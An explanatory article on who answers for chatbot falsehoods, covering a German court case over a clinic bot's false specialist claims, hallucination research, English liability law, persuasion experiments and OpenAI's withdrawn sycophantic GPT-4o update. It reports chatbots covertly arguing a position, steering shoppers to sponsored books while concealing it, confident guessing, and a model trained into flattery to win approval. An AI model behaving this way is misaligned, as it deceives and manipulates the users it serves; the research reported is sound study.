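# Who Is Answerable for What AI Assistants Tell Their Users

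## What it means to answer for a chatbot's claim

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a computer system that answers people in ordinary conversation. Some assistants, such as ChatGPT, are standalone products. Others are built into the websites of airlines, shops and medical practices, and search engines now show AI-written summaries above their results. All of them sometimes give false answers, written as fluently as true ones, and people act on what they read. Courts and regulators in several countries are now working out who must explain a false answer and bear the consequences.

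On 3 April 2025, somebody asked the chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a German company that offers minimally invasive beauty treatments, whether Rick and Nick, the two doctors who run the company, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot said they were, added that they had the necessary expertise and experience, and offered to make an appointment. In answer to two more questions, it called them "specialists in aesthetic medicine" and "specialists in aesthetic treatments", and offered an appointment each time. Neither doctor had completed any specialist training, and the last two titles do not exist in German medicine. The wording comes from the judgment, published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued the company and won.

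### The people behind the answer

Aesthetify is the deployer here, meaning the business that offers the assistant to the public. It says it hired a contractor, Curia Consulting, to develop and configure the bot. Bots of this kind usually run on a language model from a third company, the developer, which trained the model and decided how it behaves by default. The user chose the words of the question and decides what to do with the answer. Deployers defending themselves have also blamed the system itself, arguing that no human wrote the sentence.

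Lawyers work with a longer list of parties. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by six lawyers for an industry-led group and published in July 2026, sets out how existing English law applies to AI. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, lists the parties in it as data providers, developers of general-purpose models, developers of applications, hosting suppliers, users and affected third parties. None of them can see the whole chain.

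A user can also become a speaker by repeating what a chatbot says. Several works, including *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), note that prominent law firms were still filing AI-invented material in court in 2026, and that paper dates a recent example to April. A judge who receives such a filing will turn first to the lawyer who signed it.

The harm can fall on the user who believed the claim, such as a patient who books an injection with a doctor the chatbot wrongly called a specialist. It can also fall on someone who never used the chatbot. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, cite the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, whom Google's AI summary falsely identified as a sex offender. His lawsuit in Ontario was still under way when they wrote in June. Advice to double-check the answer is of little use to MacIsaac, because other people were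 reading it.

### How a model comes to state a falsehood

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words are likely to follow others. It produces an answer piece by piece, and this process does not by itself look up facts.

The obvious guess is that false answers come from false training data. Some do. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, showed that the usual training objective leads to errors even when every sentence in the training text is true. (A hallucination is a plausible false statement of this kind.) Their proof goes by way of a simpler task, telling valid statements from false ones. Use the model as a judge: count a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and as an error otherwise. Then

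$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

where err is the share of errors in what the model generates, and err with the subscript "judge" is how often the judge goes wrong on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. The two terms on the right are corrections: the ratio of possible valid statements to possible false ones, and a measure of how badly calibrated the model is. Both are small in the cases that matter here. A person has one birthday and 364 wrong dates.

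A model can learn to judge spelling because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern would let it work out a stranger's birthday. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, one should expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to hallucinate on at least a fifth of birthdays.

A model that always answered "I don't know" would make no such errors, and the second stage of training, which turns the raw model into an assistant, should make it somewhat more willing to give that answer. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, think the field's benchmarks discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so training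 for the score favours the guess. If each wrong answer instead lost nine points, guessing would raise the expected score only above 90% confidence. How far benchmarks steer training is more a matter of judgment than this arithmetic is. But if the diagnosis is right, confident guessing results partly from decisions that people made and could change.

Developers and deployers then add standing instructions, which users typically do not see. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions apply. It also contains OpenAI's promise never to deliberately compromise objectivity through its own standing instructions in products such as ChatGPT, but that promise does not cover the instructions a clinic writes for its own bot.

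Aesthetify's bot shows how much a deployer can do at this level. The company said that its contractor had trained the bot only on the company's web pages and frequently asked questions, and both sides agreed that these contained nothing false about the two doctors' qualifications. The website had at some point advertised that other doctors there held specialist titles, which may have contributed to the wrong answer, but nobody established how it arose. After the complaint, the company had the bot instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained *Facharzt*, the German word for a medical specialist, and had a filter added that removed the word from the output. According to the judgment, the bot could no longer give answers of that sort.

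Web search is another design choice that greatly affects accuracy. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC reports in February 2026. The best scored above 90%. In a comparison with web search switched off, scores fell from 89–97% to 51–61%. More than 70% of the errors came from finding the wrong source or none, rather than from misreading the right one. Kalai and colleagues point out that search does not remove the incentive to guess, because the usual grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing.

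The user's wording also affects accuracy. When the researchers added a false detail to the questions, chatbots that had scored 88–96% on well-formed questions scored between 19% and 70%, and the most vulnerable one accepted the false detail 64% of the time. People misremember things, so many users must include false details in their questions without noticing.

### Causing a claim, answering for it, being liable for it

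The causes of Aesthetify's false answer could include the statistics of the model, the way its developer trained it, the contractor's set-up, a missing filter and the phrasing of the question. The company argued in its defence that nobody could tell whether the question, faulty training data, missing safeguards or some mixture had produced the answer. That may well be true, but it doesn't settle who has to answer for the claim. Someone is answerable for a claim if they can be asked to explain it and can face consequences if it was wrong. Liability is the part of this that a court can enforce, through damages or an order to stop.

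Causing a chatbot's claim, being answerable for it and being legally liable for it often do not go together. Whoever typed the question to Aesthetify's bot helped to cause the reply but owes nobody an explanation. A business can be answerable for words that none of its staff wrote. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces consumer law, tells firms in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplies it. The developer of a general-purpose model may face hard questions from journalists or legislators even when a court would take no action. On the Taskforce's reading, such a developer is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee.

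A more exact test comes from research on government. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines an agent as accountable to a forum if the forum can request information about what the agent did, discuss that information with the agent, and sanction the agent. The forum is whoever asks for the information, and Kun's examples include a manager who reviews developers' work, voters, a regulator, and campaigners who audit a system and publish the results. The historical model is Magna Carta, the charter of 1215 under which any four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a complaint to the king and claim redress, with force to follow if he gave none.

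Kun writes, "If there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." Accountability can also fail when a deployer can be punished but can't explain what its software did. The Houston school district used a proprietary algorithm to rate its teachers, then dismissed some and raised the pay of others based on the ratings. Neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software reached them. It took about a decade and a court case to end the practice.

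Some technologists think customers alone can hold a company to account, since people will abandon a product that misleads them. Kun compares this to a king telling his barons to leave England if he plunders too much. A victim like MacIsaac also cannot punish a search engine by leaving it, because the damage comes from other people's searches.

Aesthetify's case fits the test rather well. The consumer association wrote to the company a week after the exchange, and the company admitted the error, calling it a "regrettable technical oversight". When the company would not sign a binding promise to stop, a court provided the sanction by setting fines of up to €250,000 for any repetition. Kun also includes a step that most definitions leave out, changing the AI itself, because the aim is better conduct later. The company switched the bot off as soon as the letter arrived and then reworked it, about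 a year before the judgment. The company did all the answering, and Kun allows a responsible party to stand in for the AI. Whether an AI system could ever pass the test itself is a separate question.

### What a court asks

Courts have stronger sanctions than most forums but are more selective about when to use them. A court usually asks, roughly in this order, whose statement it was, whether it was false or misleading, whether anyone was at fault, whether someone relied on it, whether harm followed, and what remedy fits. England is a useful example because the Taskforce has worked through how most of these questions apply to chatbots. However, its statement is a forecast by practitioners, and very few such cases have reached the courts.

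An AI is not a legal person and nobody can sue it, so the first step is attribution, which means treating its output as the statement of a person or company. There is no English authority on whether an AI can make a statement on someone's behalf, according to Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026). The Taskforce expects attribution to depend heavily on how a business presents its chatbot. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the firm's if the firm offers it on its website as one of its own facilities, whereas someone who passes text on as AI output, with no knowledge or belief about its content, probably has no responsibility for its accuracy.

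Vicarious liability, the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, does not cover a chatbot's claims, although the CMA's comparison with an employee resembles it. The rule requires a wrongdoer other than the employer, and in English law a machine cannot be one. The claimant must instead base the claim on what the business itself did or said. Schneier and Sanders would prefer the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, they argue, a company could replace its human writers or doctors with a cheaper machine and escape liability by doing so.

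It is often easier to determine whether a statement is false than whether it misleads, because the second depends on what an ordinary reader takes it to mean. In a defamation case, a clear warning that the text is AI-generated and may contain hallucinations can affect how an ordinary reader would understand the statement.

Fault is hard to apply to chatbots because a program is neither careful nor careless. The Taskforce suggests looking for careless human acts in design, testing or deployment that let the output through. This seems sensible given Kalai and colleagues' finding that any model that always answers can be expected to make some errors. The precautions taken against a false sentence, or their absence, are therefore much better evidence of whether anyone was careless than the sentence itself. On this approach, the developer of a narrowly targeted application is more exposed to liability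 than the developer of a general-purpose model, because the former can more easily foresee what people will ask. Deceit is harder to establish than negligence because it requires that the person behind the bot meant the output to be false, or was reckless about its truth, and also meant someone to believe it.

Reliance means acting on a claim because one believed it, so a patient who booked before asking the bot did not rely on its answer. A user's own carelessness can reduce the compensation, though Enyo Law reports that this is less likely for a private user than for a commercial one. The claimant normally also has to show that the loss would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. That can be difficult when nobody can reconstruct how the system got from input to output, and a court may ask instead whether the defendant materially contributed to the loss. The remedy may be damages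 or an injunction, which is an order to stop, with penalties for disobedience. Under UK consumer law, regulators can also impose a fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover.

Many legal routes skip some of these questions. The association that sued Aesthetify did not have to show that any patient had been misled, because German unfair-competition law requires only that a false statement be likely to lead consumers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A person defamed by a chatbot knows the claim is false and has not relied on it; in England they must show that the defendant published it and that it seriously harmed their reputation. A contractual warranty can make a firm pay even if it was not at fault. So can product liability, when a defective product kills or injures someone or damages private property, but in England this covers AI only when it is part of a physical thing such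 as a robot, so a chatbot, which is pure software, probably falls outside it. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms of English law, has said it will review this.

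## Experiments on how much chatbots change beliefs and actions

Anyone who says they relied on a chatbot is saying that its answers changed what they believed or did. Researchers have used randomised experiments to measure how often this happens. They randomly assign some people to talk with a chatbot that argues for something and others not to, then compare the two groups' opinions or choices. The groups differ only by chance at the start, so a later difference too large to be due to chance must come from the conversation.

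The measured effects vary widely. Nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade shifted political opinions by nine or ten points on a 100-point scale, and a chatbot instructed to sell got most shoppers to pick a sponsored book. But eight weeks of arguments hidden in everyday chats had almost no effect.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, published in *Science* in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they paid 76,977 British adults to take part in three experiments. Each participant rated their agreement with statements on a political issue from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models, then rated the statements again. The issues came from a politically balanced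 set of 707. The researchers instructed the model to persuade the participant of a particular position, and measured its effect as the difference in average final opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but conversations averaged seven turns.

On average the models moved opinion by 9.4 points. Conversation seems to persuade people more than a written message does. A 200-word message written by GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the same model moved people by 3.6 points more. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) had found that interactive messages on controversial American issues were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but their study was much smaller, and a small study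 can easily miss a difference of three or four points. When the British researchers followed up with participants a month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

The researchers then tried to make the models more persuasive, partly through post-training, the second stage of a model's training. They first trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the earlier experiment, which added a negligible 0.26 points. A reward model, a separate model that scores the chatbot's drafts, worked much better. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. In two open models, which anyone can download and modify, this added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3.

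The smaller of the two, a version of Meta's Llama, showed the clearest gain. In their preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues put its effect at about 6 points before the treatment and about 9 after, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. That increase is roughly the 51% they report as the largest gain from post-training, and it is not typical. Developers had already heavily post-trained the commercial models, and the reward model added only 0.63 points to their 9.8.

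The other strong influence was the prompt, meaning the model's standing instructions. The researchers compared eight. One was little more than "Be as persuasive as you can", and others called for a technique from research on persuasion, such as telling stories or reframing an argument in terms of the listener's moral values. The prompt to focus on facts and evidence worked best. Its effect was 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for the plain instruction. Moral reframing did worse than the plain instruction.

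Personalisation, which many people fear most, added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points. The researchers tested three forms, ranging from telling the model what the participant thought and why to training the reward model on each person's age, gender, party and other details. No form added more than a point. Tailoring an argument helps only if different people respond to different arguments, and these results suggest people mostly respond to the same ones.

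Model size mattered more than personalisation but less than one might expect. A tenfold increase in computing power in the first stage of training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. If that trend held, a hundredfold increase over the largest models of the time would add about 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size but post-trained differently by OpenAI, differed by 3.5 points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had found in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* that the benefit of size falls off sharply for static messages. All of these models date from mid-2025 or before, so the absolute figures could be too low for the models people use now. The ranking of the causes has probably changed less.

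That ranking matters for deciding who is answerable. To make a chatbot a strong persuader, someone has to train it to persuade or write an instruction telling it to; building a bigger model is not enough. Both the training and the instruction leave records.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues think the persuasive gains come mostly from the quantity of information. Across the different prompts, each extra checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and evidence, and fewer than ten under other prompts. Across all conditions, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect.

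The researchers also checked the accuracy of all 466,769 claims. A model with web search scored each claim from 0 to 100, and a sample of its scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). The researchers counted claims that scored above 50 as accurate, and 81% did.

Accuracy fell in most cases where persuasion rose. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the share of accurate claims from GPT-4o dropped from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, it dropped from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about two points. Training on imitation, which had not increased persuasion, raised their accuracy by about five points.

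The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. Opinion would move by 15.9 points on average, and by about 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. The chatbot would make 22.5 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate. That is nearly seven inaccurate claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

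The evidence suggests that the false claims were not what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive. This is a weak test, since the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all conditions, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The false claims look like a by-product of making many claims. That would fit the account of hallucination that Kalai and colleagues give, in which a model that must keep producing facts runs out of well-supported ones and guesses.

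A company can therefore increase the number of false things its chatbot tells people just by instructing it to be persuasive. That instruction does not obviously show the intent or recklessness that deceit requires in English law. Carelessness is easier to argue, especially now that the trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is documented. A business that tuned its chatbot to persuade and never measured the effect on accuracy would find it hard to explain why it hadn't.

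### From opinions to actions

*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, April 2026) tested whether chatbots could also get people to act, which takes more effort than moving a slider on a survey. The researchers collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 British adults in two experiments and assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, on causes including nuclear disarmament, proportional representation and the treatment of mother pigs. They instructed the model to get the participant to sign without revealing this purpose. A control group talked with a model about something neutral, such as recycling. Participants could then open the petition, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and sign, and the researchers counted only those who finished.

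In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, in March 2026, which used different instructions and a partly new set of models, the increase was 19.7 points. Donations also rose, though by less. In the first experiment, participants gave the campaigning organisation about eight pence more out of a bonus of between 50 pence and £4, and they were 11.3 points more likely to leave a donation with it when offered another charity. The effect was weakest on a deliberately tedious task in which people could click up to 100 times to raise money. They made 2.3 more clicks, and this increase was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded.

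The conversations that changed opinions most apparently did not also get the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instruction in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05, which is close to zero. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. These figures alone are not strong evidence. With 15 data points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true one of anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and the range is wider still with eight. The figures also compare conditions, not individuals, so they don't show whether a person whose opinion moved was more likely to sign.

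Instructing the model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions in both experiments, but in the second it produced the smallest gain in signatures of the eight instructions, 16.2 points. Instructing it to help people form a concrete plan of when and how to act raised signatures by 21.2 points, and letting it combine every technique raised them by 23.7. How much participants said they had learned closely predicted how much their opinions changed, but did not predict whether they signed.

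An exploratory analysis suggests why. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. The chatbot seems to have got sympathisers to act on a view they already held. This complicates the common picture of reliance, in which a claim changes a belief and the belief then changes an action. Somebody who already wanted a beauty treatment might book one because a chatbot nudged them, without having changed their mind about much. The actions in these experiments also required little of participants, so the same effects may not carry over to surgery or a tenancy.

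### Eight weeks of covert argument

All these participants had accepted payment to discuss a subject the researchers chose. *The levers of political persuasion* ends with a doubt about whether people would have such conversations voluntarily. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested this in a field experiment, which they reported in November 2026 in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

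Researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and a choice of two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For 1,422 people, they added a hidden instruction to argue against the person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. The chatbot was told to do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when talk of jobs, money or taxes gave it a natural opening. Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, but had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income as part of the final survey.

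Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average). The margin of error just reaches zero. The one open conversation moved attitudes about ten times as much, by 0.49 points, or 0.36 standard deviations. The researchers also treated one question, on a payment of $1,500 a month, as a ballot. The open conversation would have shifted the vote by 21 percentage points, while the covert arguments would have shifted it by one, which is indistinguishable from no shift.

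The models and the instruction were probably not poor at persuasion. In a separate trial before launch, single conversations with the same two models moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations. During the first four weeks, the researchers also tried a similar instruction about social media and paid people to discuss that subject. This moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later.

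Rarity is a better explanation, though it covers only part of the gap. After five weeks, just a third of the covert group had been in any conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, and the share rose to 60%. Even so, the assistant brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations. To allow for this, they divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its side, which was 51 percentage points:

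$$\frac{0.034}{0.51} \approx 0.07$$

If the instruction worked only through such conversations, its effect on the people who had one because of it was 0.068, by the paper's own figure. That is about twice the overall effect but only about a fifth of 0.36.

The arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. Repeating the arguments did not obviously help. The third of participants whose earlier chats offered the most openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but the top third's opinions moved no further than the bottom third's.

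Timing also makes the comparison a little unfair to the covert arguments. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect as soon as it ended, when most of the covert remarks were days or weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the subject within 24 hours of the final survey, the covert effect on those exposed was about 0.14 standard deviations. With a one-week window, it was 0.09. These groups were not random, so the figures only suggest that the effect fades. If the open conversation's effect faded as Hackenburg and colleagues found with GPT-4o, about 0.14 of its 0.36 standard deviations would be left after a month. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much actually lasted. The gap in lasting influence may therefore be a good deal smaller than "ten times."

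The covert effect is still not large. A determined company could do more than these researchers did, for example by training the model to persuade or by having it raise the subject more often. But even with this restrained version, people rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to keep using it. The researchers also chose a subject on which they expected opinions to move easily, and they would expect a smaller effect on a more divisive one.

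The experiment is less reassuring about disputes over false claims than about elections. Its covert arguments failed partly because people seldom talked about anything related, whereas the person who asked Aesthetify's chatbot about the doctors' qualifications had raised the subject and wanted an answer. But nobody had told that chatbot to persuade anyone, so the large effects of open persuasion do not apply to it either. The experiments do not cover cases where somebody asks a factual question and gets a confident wrong answer. They also provide little evidence about sycophancy, in which a model influences people by agreeing with them.

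### Sponsored recommendations

Shopping is closer to that situation, because customers ask for a recommendation and are ready to act on it. Sellers also have a reason to steer the answer. Google extended ads in its AI summaries to desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked with a chatbot running on one of five leading models. The researchers varied the chatbot's instructions.

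| How participants chose | Picked a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

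The detection score is the share of correct answers among the books a participant named as promoted. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero. A book picked at random would have been sponsored about 20% of the time.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot had little effect. Instructing the chatbot to persuade, which a deployer could do in an afternoon, had a very large effect with all five models, each from a different company.

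The labels had surprisingly little effect, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant. The researchers had sized their groups to detect differences of about ten points, and the people who saw labels took part a few weeks after those who did not, so a modest benefit is quite possible. But it would have to be much larger to bring people back to the choices they made with a search page. In politics, a warning about the chatbot's motives has worked somewhat better. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of their 2,144 American participants that ChatGPT was biased against their party before it tried to correct an economic misconception they held. The warning reduced the effect of the correction by 28%, so most of the effect remained there too. Because the chatbot was right, the result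 also shows that a warning can backfire.

Salvi and colleagues found that the chatbots rarely made things up about the books, and that invention was only about three percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of others. Adding caveats to the competing books and describing them flatly best predicted that a customer would choose a sponsored one. A customer who reread the transcript might not find a single false sentence, so any claim of liability would have to be that the advice as a whole was misleading.

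It is unclear how much harm was done. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept it whether or not the chatbot had pushed it. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by about five points in the groups that had met a persuasive chatbot, but most of those who had chosen the book over the dollar stood by that choice. These were novels costing less than ten dollars, though. In an earlier test of 23 leading models, described in *Just Ask for a Table*, most recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a gentle nudge from the operator. Users had an easy defence, since the best short counter-instruction cut sponsored recommendations by a factor of 47 across ten open models, and to zero in two from OpenAI. But users have to suspect something before they type it, and only 22% of the people who met Salvi and colleagues'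 openly persuasive chatbot reported noticing any bias.

There is less evidence from everyday use. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) found that searches for a brand rose by 4.3 percentage points after a chatbot recommended it to someone with no recent contact with it. However, Iannelli and Ai work for the company that runs the panel used in the study, could not randomise, and did not observe purchases.

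### How many believers owe their belief to the conversation

Every figure so far is an average over a group, but a court usually wants to know about one person. The following hypothetical example shows how much a court can learn about one person from an average.

Suppose that 40% of a group would hold a certain belief without talking to a chatbot, and that 50% hold it after they do. The conversation has raised the share of believers by ten percentage points. Out of every 100 people, 50 now believe, and 40 of those would have believed anyway. If the conversation pushed nobody the other way, the share of believers who owe their belief to it is

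$$\frac{0.50 - 0.40}{0.50} = 0.20$$

or 20%. Pick one of the 50 believers at random and the odds are four to one that they would have believed it regardless.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the conversation turned nobody against the belief. If the chatbot's pushiness put off five of the 40 people who would otherwise have believed, then 15 others must have been persuaded for the total to reach 50, and the share of believers who owe their belief to the conversation is 15 out of 50, or 30%. In the most extreme case, the conversation put off all 40 and persuaded 50 different people, and the share is 100%. Researchers who find that 40% believe without the conversation and 50% believe with it cannot tell these cases apart, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the conversation. They can conclude only that the share is at least 20%.

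Suppose a court asks whether the chatbot more likely than not made the difference. Under the assumption, the share must exceed one half, which requires the conversation to more than double the number of believers, from 40% to over 80% in the example. A chatbot can be very persuasive by the standards of political research and still have a much smaller effect than that.

In the book experiment, the persuasive chatbot does pass the 50% mark. It accounts for (61.2 − 22.4) / 61.2, or about 63%, of the sponsored choices people made with it when compared with the search page, and 56% when compared with the neutral chatbot. Which comparison is right depends on what the seller would otherwise have offered, which is not a statistical question. For the chatbot that concealed its purpose, the same calculation gives 45% against the search page and 34% against the neutral chatbot. It would therefore be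 harder to hold a seller answerable for the covert version, because fewer customers would notice the steering, and on these figures alone a customer who did complain could not show that it had probably changed their choice.

Individual changes are even harder to infer from averages on opinion scales. An average shift of ten points out of a hundred could mean that everyone moved by ten points or that one person in ten moved from one end to the other. The averages also combine people who respond very differently, as with the petitions, where most of the extra signatures came from existing supporters. In a single case, it can help to know what the person had said or planned beforehand, exactly what they asked, and what they did in the hour after the answer. In suits over physical injury, too, an average effect can show that a chatbot can influence people, but not that it influenced a particular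 user.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users and leads one in a hundred of them to a false belief. It has then misled ten thousand people. A regulator could act on that figure, but none of those people could use it to prove that the chatbot had misled them.

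## The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it had made the model flatter users. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI had not intended the flattery, whereas the chatbots in the persuasion experiments were following instructions.

OpenAI published two explanations, a brief one on 29 April 2025, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The account below of what happened inside the company is OpenAI's, and outsiders cannot check it against the internal test results.

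### How approval entered the training

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in less than a year. For each update, the company first trains the model on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure things such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users.

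The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose a user is wrong about something and the model drafts two replies. The primary signal gives 0.8 to the reply that corrects the user and 0.6 to the one that agrees. Users' thumbs give them 0.5 and 0.8. If approval has weight *w* in the total score, the replies tie when

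$$0.8(1-w) + 0.5w = 0.6(1-w) + 0.8w$$

which gives *w* = 0.4. Below that weight, training favours the correction; above it, training favours agreement. Several changes that each raise the weight a little could look harmless in separate tests and still take it past 0.4 together. OpenAI did not give its real weights.

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a model can learn to exploit quirks in the people who rate it, so that its answers look better without being better. The GPT-4o example depends on users rewarding agreement even when they are wrong, but people's taste for agreement is weaker than this suggests. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), examined three collections of answers that people had compared and rated. In most comparisons in two of the collections, and in the largest share in the third, the preferred answer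 was exactly as agreeable as the other one. Where they differed, the preferred answer was more often the more agreeable one, by 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points, and the margin was often largest where the user was right.

An important exception was the margin of 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or a personal relationship. Chatbot Arena is a site where ordinary users vote for the answer they like better. The same margin was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a collection whose creators recruited raters in five countries to study differences in values. Chatbot Arena looks like the closest of the three to a thumbs-up button, so OpenAI's explanation is plausible. The contrast also suggests that a developer can get ratings that favor flattery less by choosing its raters and questions differently.

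Flattery may also come from the language models that developers use to grade answers, as well as from users' votes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an automated grader favour agreement. They trained a small model with grading instructions that either emphasised or suppressed each value. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points, which is modest given that they had chosen the values to produce this effect.

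### Why the update shipped

Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs automated tests, has expert staff talk with the model, and tries it on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions in live use. The automated tests of the April update looked good, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style.

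OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while and the company's own behaviour rules discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had favourable numbers and a few uneasy testers. It relied on the numbers, and later wrote that this was "the wrong call."

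The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. Among other things, it counted thumbs-ups, which the new reward signal had also trained the model to get. A model that had learned to win approval by flattering users would be expected to do well on the test.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

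### What flattery does to people's judgement

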